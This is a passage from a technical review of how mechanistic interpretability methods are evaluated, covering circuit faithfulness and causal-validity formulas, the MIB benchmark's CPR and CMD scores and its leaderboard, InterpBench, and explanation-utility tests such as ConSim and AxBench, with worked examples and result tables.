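| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

EAP-IG is edge attribution patching with gradients averaged along a path, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to drop. If the ideal score is 1, Edge Pruning is the worst of the four with averages and the best with counterfactual values. The comparison with counterfactual values isn't neutral, because the researchers chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits for having reached at least 0.85 with counterfactual values on other prompts. The circuit found by hand didn't have to pass that test.

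The same paper shows that even a stable score might establish little. With averages, the hand-found circuit's score of 0.956 looks excellent. The circuit chooses the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gives the right answer on the other 84.8%. An average over all prompts can't reveal this, because the model rarely errs. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

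Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore propose that a circuit should reproduce the model's errors as well as its successes. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. This test is more relevant for someone who wants to know why a model fails, but errors tend to be close calls that a small disturbance can reverse. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap in agreement shrank in several other tasks, though it persisted for all the circuits in the table.

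### Five criteria for every method

Barez and colleagues respond to the confusion with a framework of five criteria, which they intend for all families of methods:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether a method's scores match the effects of actual interventions.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- Stability: whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed.
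- Causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific.
- Human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation.

"Faithfulness" has yet another meaning in this framework. The main measure of attribution faithfulness is the correlation, over many inputs, between a method's score for a component and the effect of intervening on that component. A method whose scores were always ten times too large would still have a perfect correlation, so the framework also measures the average error. Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient, but the framework classes those properties under causal validity.

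The formulas for causal validity are the most precise part. Let M be a performance measure, B the behaviour under study, and S the set of components. Then

necessity = 1 − M(model with S ablated) / M(model)

sufficiency = M(model with everything except S ablated) / M(model)

specificity = |effect of ablating S on B| / sum of |effects of ablating S on B and on the control behaviours|

where M and the effects are averages over prompts. In the toy example, y has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

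Sufficiency is close to circuit faithfulness but doesn't subtract m(nothing). The circuit with a logit difference of +2.1 has a sufficiency of 2.1 / 3.5, or 60%, with either counterfactual. Its faithfulness was 80% with one and 60% with the other. The subtraction matters when chance performance is well above zero. If a model gets 90% on a two-choice test and guessing gets 50%, guessing has a sufficiency of 56%. A circuit that gets 70% on the same test has a sufficiency of 78% but a faithfulness of 50%.

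Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use two of the same words for different formulas. To measure necessity, they ablate the circuit, separately ablate a random set of the same size and composition, and divide the difference in accuracy by the model's normal accuracy. Suppose accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 30% without the circuit, and falls to 60% without the random set. Necessity is 67% by Barez and colleagues' formula and 33% by Li and Subramani's. (Barez and colleagues also recommend a comparison with random components, but as a separate step.)

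The two versions of specificity differ more fundamentally, because they make different comparisons. Barez and colleagues ablate one circuit and compare the damage across behaviours. Li and Subramani take one task and compare the damage from its own circuit with the damage from other tasks' circuits. A circuit for addition that harms only addition is perfectly specific by the first definition, but not specific at all by the second if other tasks' circuits harm addition just as much. Barez and colleagues' score also depends on the number of control behaviours. A circuit that damages every behaviour equally scores 1/2 with one control and 1/6 with five.

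It is still useful to distinguish whether a circuit is necessary for a task from whether it is specific to that task. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were necessary for most tasks. But when they used EAP-IG to find the circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. These ablations replaced activations with zeros, and the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used average activations instead, so not every finding depends on the replacement value.

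### A common scale or common names?

Barez and colleagues also recommend how to apply the five criteria to each family of methods. In shortened form, their priorities are:

| Criterion | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Probes | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Feature scores against interventions | Edge or component scores against interventions; counterfactual recovery | Importance according to the probe against interventions | Predicted against observed effects |
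| Completeness | Reconstruction; loss recovery; unexplained variance | Share of inputs affected; loss or behaviour recovered | Coverage of concepts or behaviours in different data | Coverage of relevant behaviours |
| Stability | Same features across seeds | Seeds, settings, paraphrases | Seeds and training samples | Seeds, strengths, paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity | The same, plus swaps between inputs | Necessity, specificity, interventions on the direction | Effectiveness, specificity, side effects |
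| Human interpretability | Consistent descriptions of features | Descriptions of the circuit; sparsity against variance explained | What the training examples share; search for confounders | What the training examples share; search for confounders |

The methods use the word "completeness" for different measures. In the toy example, an autoencoder that reconstructed x would explain 98% of the variance, but ablating x would make no difference on any of the inputs. The same result is nearly complete by a measure for autoencoders and entirely incomplete by a measure for circuits. There is also no way to convert between 90% of variance and 90% of relevant behaviours. The last row has a different problem, which is that the test doesn't match the definition. Barez and colleagues define human interpretability by whether explanations help people, but a search for confounders in a probe's training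 data tests the data, and the probe can pass without anyone understanding anything better.

Causal validity comes closest to a common scale. Each of the four methods can identify something to remove, whether a feature, a set of edges or a direction, and the necessity formula then applies unchanged. The table only lists priorities, so a researcher could calculate necessity for all four methods, provided she used the same behaviour, performance measure and replacement value each time. The framework doesn't specify the replacement value, requiring only "some reference values", although Miller and colleagues showed how much the result depends on it. With the two-name counterfactual, ablating the whole model changes performance from +3.5 to −3.5, a necessity of 2, whereas using three unrelated names would give about 1. The researcher would also have to report how much of the model each method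 removed, because removing a circuit of 6,498 edges can easily do more damage than removing one direction, even if the circuit is not a better explanation.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method's results can depend on the task, so one that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Testing all five criteria is also expensive, particularly because the fifth requires human studies. They describe the framework as a starting point for standardisation and ask researchers to report all five results instead of only the favourable ones.

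## Benchmarks that fix the task, the data and the score

Of the seven papers that Miller and colleagues compared, no two tested circuits in the same way. In a benchmark, the designers fix the prompts, counterfactuals, replacement values and scoring formula in advance, so any difference between two methods' scores must come from the methods or from how their users tuned them. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released such a benchmark for language models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It covers methods that find circuits and methods that find where a model represents an intermediate variable, but not methods that return token scores, documents or sentences.

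### What MIB fixes

MIB has five groups of tasks, all with short answers:

| Task | Example | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | The Mary and John sentence | 1,000 public, 1,000 private |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 1,000 and 1,000, for addition and again for subtraction |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colours to choose from | 50 and 50 |
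| ARC | School science questions with four choices | 1,188 and 1,188 easy; 586 and 586 hard |
| RAVEL (causal variables only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | 1,000 |

The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Excluding tasks on which a model's accuracy is below 75% leaves twelve combinations of model and task for circuits.

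Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so two teams can't get different results by writing different counterfactuals. Entrants can't see the private test prompts and must upload their results for scoring. For the Mary and John task, the private prompts use names and objects that never occur in the public data, so a method can't do well by fitting particular names. The multiple-choice test is small enough for chance to affect scores. If a method's true success rate is 90%, its score on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

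MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a team uploads nine circuits or one set of scores. In the causal variable track, it uploads a featurizer, which converts an activation vector into new coordinates, and an inverse that converts them back. The team also states which coordinates hold the variable and where in the model to look.

Suppose the variable is the carried 1 in addition. In 12 + 9, the ones digits sum to 11, so a 1 carries into the tens column and the answer is 21. The organisers run the model on 12 + 9, replace the chosen coordinates with their values from a sum without a carry, such as 12 + 5, convert the result back and let the model continue. If those coordinates hold the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 11. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Arad and colleagues also call this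 score faithfulness, although it has little in common with the ratio of the same name for circuits.

### A common size for unlike circuits

A larger circuit usually recovers more of the model's behaviour, so circuits have to be compared at equal size. MIB measures size by the rule mentioned earlier, under which a component counts as all its outgoing edges. In full,

weighted edge count = sum over the circuit's edges of (neurons kept in the edge's source / all neurons in that source)

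A circuit consisting of head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, with its 76 outgoing edges and all 768 of its neurons, has a size of 76. If it keeps only 192 of the neurons, its size falls to 19. These sizes are 0.23% and 0.06% of the 32,491 edges in the model's graph.

By this count, including a whole component adds many edges to a circuit. MIB's smallest circuits have only 32 edges in GPT-2 small, and head 9.9 alone has more than twice that many. An edge method could keep only the few edges of head 9.9 that matter for the task and use the rest of the edge limit elsewhere. Heads in earlier layers add more edges because more components come after them. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so including it adds five times as many edges as including head 9.9.

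### From a curve to two scores

For each circuit, the organisers replace everything outside it with counterfactual values and compute the faithfulness ratio from the previous section. The output measure is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual. MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

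Here are two invented curves:

| Share of the model kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The definition of faithfulness fixes both ends, since an empty circuit must score 0 and the full model 1. To find the area, we multiply the width of each interval by the average height of the curve there:

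CPR of A = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.87

CPR of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.39

A's curve never rises above 1, so its CMD is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. For B, we average the distances from 1 instead of the heights:

CMD of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.49

B wins on CPR and A wins on CMD.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the model it came from. GPT-2 small has heads that suppress the right name, such as 10.7 and 11.10. Suppose a circuit leaves them out and reaches a logit difference of +7.0 on the Mary and John prompt, where the full model reaches +3.5 and the counterfactual gives −3.5. Its faithfulness is (7.0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5), or 1.5. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model do the task, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including the parts that suppress the right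 answer.

### Results on circuits

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods did best on circuits, together with methods that optimise a mask, which learn by gradient descent which components to keep. Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran the competition that Arad and colleagues report. Four teams entered ten methods, three teams in the circuit track with eight methods and one team in the causal variable track with two. The table gives scores for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task:

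| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned constants | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, path through input embeddings | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Entry: average of several methods ("hybrid ensemble") | 2.43 | 0.03 |
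| Entry: better choice of edges | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| Entry: scores for whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 |

The top three rows differ in the replacement value used to find the circuit, but the test always uses counterfactual values. A circuit found with averages is therefore tested with different values from those used to find it, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.29 and 0.03. Miller and colleagues showed with their compiled transformer that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation. The gap is good evidence for using the same replacement values in the search and the test, but weaker evidence that counterfactual values are better in general.

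The CPR and CMD columns also can't describe the same circuits. If S is the area between the line at 1 and the parts of the curve below it, and O is the area between the line and the parts above it, then CPR = 1 − S + O and CMD = S + O. CPR therefore can't differ from 1 by more than CMD. (For method B, S is 0.05 and O is 0.44, so CPR is 1.39 and CMD is 0.49.) But edge attribution patching with counterfactual values has a CPR of 1.20, which differs from 1 by 0.20, and a CMD of only 0.03. The organisers most likely ranked edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute size for CMD. A signed ranking puts edges that hurt the right answer last, so the circuits overshoot. A ranking by size adds those edges early, which keeps the circuit closer to the model. A method with good scores in both columns has therefore probably not found a single circuit that does well on both measures.

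The choice of score can change which of two methods ranks higher. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, edge attribution patching scores better with averages than with counterfactual values on CPR (0.71 against 0.26), but slightly worse on CMD, where lower is better (0.18 against 0.15). On the hard ARC questions in Llama-3.1, EAP-IG through the input embeddings has the best CPR of the methods tested, while plain edge attribution patching has the best CMD.

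Exact activation patching of every edge doesn't always beat its gradient approximations. On the Mary and John task it has a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2 small, above EAP-IG, but only 1.21 in Qwen-2.5, where both versions of EAP-IG reach 1.63. Exact patching correctly measures the effect of each edge on its own, but MIB measures how edges work as a group, and single effects don't simply add up when one component can take over from another. An approximation can therefore be less accurate about single edges and still produce a better circuit.

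In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores that several methods gave each edge, and also used a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower one. The hybrid ensemble in the table does both, and had the highest CPR in all three combinations of model and task they entered. Another team kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign, then reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. Its method had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it got 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. The team that scored whole paths did very well on GPT-2 small but badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57 compared with 0.72 for random selection.

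Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. No team covered every combination, and the organisers didn't measure running time, so an empty cell could mean the method was too slow or the team had too few GPUs. Differences of 0.01 also deserve little weight. The competition paper labels all its scores as results on the private test set, but the baseline scores appear to come from MIB's main tables instead of its separate private-set tables, so entries and baselines may not have been tested on the same prompts.

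### Results on causal variables

In the other track, distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from examples with known expected answers, did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. The alternatives learn a mask, which selects coordinates to swap. The coordinates can be the raw entries of the activation vector, its principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. These are the average scores over layers in Llama-3.1, in percent:

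| Method | Continent of a city | Carried 1 | Position of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 68 | 47 | 66 |
| Mask on principal components | 62 | 37 | 53 |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 | 38 | 58 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 35 | 46 |

The mask on SAE features scored below the mask on raw coordinates in all twelve cases where Arad and colleagues list both. When only the best layer is counted, it scored higher in three of the twelve, by one point each time. Both masks learn from the same labelled examples, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The result is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, whose purpose is to find better coordinates than the raw ones. However, an autoencoder learns its features without any information about which variable will be tested, and it may represent "carry the 1" with many features or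 none. The test doesn't show whether its features are useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought of yet.

The average over layers matters because the best layer can be too easy a test. In Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector at the best layer changed the multiple-choice answer letter as predicted on 100% of prompts. By that layer, the vector may hold the chosen letter and little else that affects the answer, so a perfect score there doesn't show that a featurizer has separated anything. Averaged over layers, swapping the whole vector scored 61% and distributed alignment search scored 95%.

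The one team that entered this track added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. On the continent variable in Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 75% to 84% with a simple nonlinearity and to 83% with an additional small network. On the carried 1, the simple version scored 53%, no better than the original method.

Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain. A probe with too many weights has the same problem. The simple featurizer is less flexible than the one with the extra network but did about as well on most variables, which is mildly reassuring. Training both on a randomly initialised model would be a better control, because a high score there could only come from the featurizer.

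### The top of the leaderboard in 2026

MIB still accepts entries, and a newer one, MAttr, scores far higher than any in the competition. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr as a way to learn a mask for every circuit size at once. Each component has a trainable score. At each step, the method picks a random size k, turns the scores into a soft mask that keeps about k components, and fills in the rest from the counterfactual. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. The final scores give a single ranking of components, which can be used to select a circuit of any size.

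In September 2026, MAttr was first on the official leaderboard, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led in every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Arora and colleagues treat CPR as the main score, and an average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits far overshoot the full model. By the rule above, the same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6. A method that recovered nothing until it had put back the last edge would have a CMD of only about 1. The overshoot is unsurprising, because training pushes the logit difference up and doesn't stop at the model's own value. A private test set can't prevent it, since it also occurs on new prompts. MAttr has found components that strongly favour the right answer, but CPR doesn't measure whether the model normally reaches that answer through them.

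Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. First, overshoot at some circuit sizes can cancel out failure at others. Second, MIB tests mostly small circuits but computes the area under the faithfulness curve on a linear scale, so the interval from 50% to 100% of the model takes up half the width and everything below 1% takes up a hundredth. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 between 50% and 100%.

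They propose a second score, compactness. For each circuit size, it takes the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, then averages these shares on a logarithmic scale. A share can't exceed 1, so overshoot doesn't raise the score. MAttr's lead mostly disappears on compactness. Depending on the unit, it is ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind. But compactness ignores partial effects. If a circuit closes most of the gap between two names without reversing their order, that prompt adds nothing to the score.

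*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested MAttr's published circuits on MIB against its own method, JuntaLearner, which looks for sets of components that do the most damage when patched at the same time, so it can find both a head and its backup. The comparison used the public test prompts and circuits made of whole components. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which is an average CMD of 0.24 against 0.92. Random selection gets between 0.68 and 0.75 in MIB's own results, so if the two sets of figures are comparable, MAttr did worse than chance on CMD despite leading on CPR.

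A third summary puts MAttr ahead again. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a circuit recognition score (CRS), which caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

CRS = Σ w × min(1, faithfulness) / Σ w

Here w is the difference between the logarithms of neighbouring circuit sizes. On this scale, circuits from 0.1% to 1% of the model count for about a third of the total. MAttr recovers the behaviour with smaller circuits, so it has the higher CRS for faithfulness.

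Summaries also conflict for reasons other than the overshoot. In one of their examples, from a grammar task in the model Qwen3-1.7B, one curve rises from the smallest circuits onward, while another stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the model and then slightly overshoots. The late curve scores higher on both of MIB's measures, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a 1 − CMD of 0.95 against 0.94. The early curve scores higher on CRS, 0.76 against 0.59, and is the better choice for someone who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand.

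Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure what happens when they patch the circuit itself. "Kill" is the share of task performance that this destroys. "Net" is kill, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks. It resembles the specificity criterion of Barez and colleagues, but uses subtraction instead of division. JuntaLearner beat MAttr on both measures in MIB, partly because its training patches the circuit, as a test of kill does, while MAttr's training patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does.

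Their main experiments, outside MIB, include an important older baseline: patching one head at a time and ranking the heads by signed effect. These are average CRS values over fifteen combinations of model and task:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
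| Single-head patching, by absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

JuntaLearner and the older method, single-head patching, are practically tied. JuntaLearner scores higher when it is configured separately for each task, but the researchers used the same scores to choose those configurations. Keeping the sign of the effects improves single-head patching more than switching to JuntaLearner does. The stronger argument for JuntaLearner is its speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

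### A model with a known circuit

All of these scores compare a circuit with the model's behaviour, and none can show that a method found the right parts of GPT-2 small or Llama-3.1. MIB therefore includes a small fifth model from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits.

Most of these models start from a program that a compiler can turn into a transformer, like the one Miller and colleagues used. Others start from a hand-specified circuit for indirect object identification. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so the researchers train a fresh transformer to follow the program or circuit. During training, they swap a component's activation between two inputs and require the output to change just as it would if they swapped the matching variable in the program or circuit. They also require swaps in components outside the circuit to have no effect. The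 paper reports that without this second requirement, the trained models failed to implement the circuits correctly.

With an answer key, one can ask whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. On the whole collection, ACDC was substantially better at this than an older mask-learning method, subnetwork probing, and statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. MIB scores the ranking by the probability that a true edge comes before a false one, so guessing should give about 0.5:

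| Method | Score against the known circuit | CMD on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, path through input embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Two of the three methods that tie for the best CMD have the lowest scores against the known circuit, apart from random. This check therefore doesn't support using CMD to choose among these methods, though one small model isn't enough to show that CMD is misleading, and the differences between 0.71 and 0.81 may not hold on other models. All five methods did beat chance. The circuit entries in the BlackboxNLP competition weren't scored in this check, so nobody knows whether their gains in CPR and CMD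 came with better recovery of true edges.

*InterpBench* argues that its collection is still useful even though the models are tiny and each has a single algorithmic circuit, because a method that can't recover accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. Failure is informative, though a method could conceivably fail because of how these models were trained. Success is weaker evidence because the training removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, so the models shouldn't contain the backup heads that make GPT-2 small hard to analyse. A method that ignores backups could do perfectly on *InterpBench* and still miss them in an ordinary language model.

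### Where the benchmark stops

MIB's two tracks have no common scale. Averaging a CMD of 0.03 with an accuracy of 75% would require deciding how to weigh a correctly located variable against edges. Arad and colleagues present the tracks as tests of different abilities, finding the components behind a behaviour and finding a variable inside an activation. This is reasonable, but it means a developer can't use MIB to decide whether circuits or featurizers would help her more. Arora and colleagues narrow the gap somewhat with an extension called MIB+, which applies the circuit scores to MLP neurons and SAE features at each token, though 1% of the neurons and 1% of the SAE features are still different amounts of the model.

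The models are also small and old by current standards. The organisers chose them because they span a range of sizes, families and abilities, and because interpretability researchers already study them. Results on them are therefore easier to compare with earlier work than to extend to much larger models. Rankings change even across the models and tasks in MIB. Node attribution patching with integrated gradients, which scores whole components, has a CPR of 0.76 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, far below the best edge methods. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, it has a CPR of 1.87, the highest of any method listed. Arora and colleagues found that methods disagree mainly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads, so a comparison restricted to heads could make methods look more alike than they are.

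A more basic worry is that researchers will work on whatever the benchmark measures. MAttr's score of 5.6 suggests that they can raise a score well past the point where it describes the model. But a fixed test makes narrow questions much easier to answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new rule for computing gradients by inserting it into two of MIB's attribution methods and changing nothing else, so readers can attribute any change in CMD to the rule.

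MIB is less useful for studying behaviours that have no right answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The paper adopts MIB's distinction between methods that score components and methods that score edges, but anchoring has no correct token whose logit could be compared with a wrong one's. So the researchers had to choose their own measure and check that it tracked anchoring in the model's behaviour before they could look for a circuit.

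Finding a circuit also does not show what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar datasets test only whether methods can locate a circuit. It proposes a benchmark in which AI agents receive a circuit and have to explain what each component does and how the components work together. The benchmark builds on *InterpBench*, whose models each have a known circuit that serves as a reference for the explanations. The circuits that MIB scores in its four main models have no such reference.

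## Comparing methods by what they help someone do

MIB can't rank circuits against featurizers because it scores them on different scales. A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring how well a user does a job with each method's explanation, instead of scoring the explanation itself. The same user, either a person or another language model, does the same job with each explanation in turn.

Barez and colleagues give a formula for the job of predicting what a model will do:

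explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Their debugging utility has the same form but counts errors fixed instead of correct predictions. The subtraction matters because people and language models can often predict a model quite well without any explanation.

### Predicting a model's answers

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared six kinds of explanation by how well they helped one model predict another's answers. A target model answered a question about a passage, and the researchers produced an explanation of that answer. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the target's answer to a different question about the same passage, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in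 the passage.

The explanations began as different types of output. An attribution method scored the sentences or words of the passage, and a template turned the top result into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A chain of thought was the reasoning the target model wrote before it answered.

Suppose that GPT-5-mini predicts 600 of Llama-3-8B's 1,204 answers correctly without an explanation. (The 600 is invented, but the gains below are real.) With the top-scoring sentence it gets 204 more right, and with the chain of thought 289 more:

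utility of the top sentence = 804/1,204 − 600/1,204 = 16.9 percentage points

utility of the chain of thought = 889/1,204 − 600/1,204 = 24.0 percentage points

A set of attribution scores and a paragraph of reasoning are now on the same scale. These are the gains for all six explanations and three target models, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
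| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence plus its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The third explanation adds words to the second, yet for Llama-3-8B it helped only about half as much. A user who ignored the extra words would have done equally well with either, so the lower score reflects how GPT-5-mini reads explanations as well as the information in them.

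Much of the chain of thought's lead also comes from information about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, it still raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of its gain for Llama itself. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A reader can guess from this that a competent model won't give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. To find out what Llama's reasoning reveals about Llama in particular, it would be better to compare it with another model's reasoning than with no explanation.

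### When the user can do without the explanation

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers, models that sort texts into classes such as professions or emotions, by how well the concepts helped a user predict the classifier's output. A concept is a direction in activation space, which the researchers described mainly by the words that activate it most. The user, usually GPT-4o-mini, read a description of the task and the concepts that mattered for each class. In most versions, it also saw some examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. It got no explanations for the new texts, because these would have revealed the answers.

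Using a language model as the user let the study cover 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, method and other settings for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation out of positive amounts of a few concepts, came first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, and the classifier's raw neurons came fourth. Concepts from principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD) helped less than giving no explanation, which came fifth.

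This ranking depended on hiding the class names. When GPT-4o-mini was given the names "surgeon" and "dentist", explanations made no significant difference, probably because it classified the texts on its own. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues therefore also ran versions with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations clearly helped in those.

A follow-up with the same lead author, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on both versions. It repeats the experiment with newer models as users and adds word attributions and written rationales. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts by design, so a user who always gave the true class would score 50%. But with only the task description and the class names, users scored above 70% on several datasets, so they also matched more than 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).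 Perhaps some of those texts were ambiguous or had the wrong label, which led different models to the same mistake.

Good and bad explanations can get the same score because so much is predictable in advance. In a test that involved classifying people as dentists, physicians or surgeons, SVD and the sparse autoencoder both averaged 71.2%. The sparse autoencoder's concept for dentists included "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's was a list of academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted as evidence against the dentist class.

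Hiding the class names introduces a different shortcut. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues added a baseline that explains each prediction by naming the predicted class, for example by giving "surgeon" as the concept behind "Class_0". This baseline beat every real method, although it shows the user what the label stands for but not how the classifier chooses it. A high score under hidden names may therefore mean only that an explanation helps the user decode the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since a synonym gives the same hint.

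Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers therefore recommend difficult or novel tasks, more examples of the classifier's errors, and a baseline that leaks the labels. Their users were language models with at most 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of the same explanations.

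It is also unclear how far these results apply to people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and human participants led to similar conclusions, but they acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility for human users, but note that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used.

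### Detecting and steering a concept

Two other common jobs are detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering a model to write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its 500 concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and a language model wrote texts containing each one. The test texts without the concept included hard cases, which used a related word in a different sense.

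For detection, each method gives every text a score. The measure is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations, its weights or its prompt, and gave it an ordinary instruction. A language model then graded the response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

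steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any grade of 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a model writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the instruction.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
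| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

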